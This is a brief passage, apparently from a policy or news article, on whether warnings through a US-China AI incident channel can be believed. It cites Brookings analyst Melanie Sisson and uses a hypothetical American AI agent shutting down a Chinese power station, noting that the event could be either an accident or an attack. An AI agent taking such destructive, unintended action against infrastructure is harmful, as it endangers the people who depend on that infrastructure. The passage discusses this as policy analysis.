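A warning must also be believable. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes two kinds of incident the channel might handle, accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. If an American agent shut down a Chinese power station, Beijing would have to decide which had happened. Washington would call it an accident in either case, so that claim alone would prove little. Records of the agent's instructions would be better evidence, but if the agent were military, they would also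 reveal how the United States attacks power stations.
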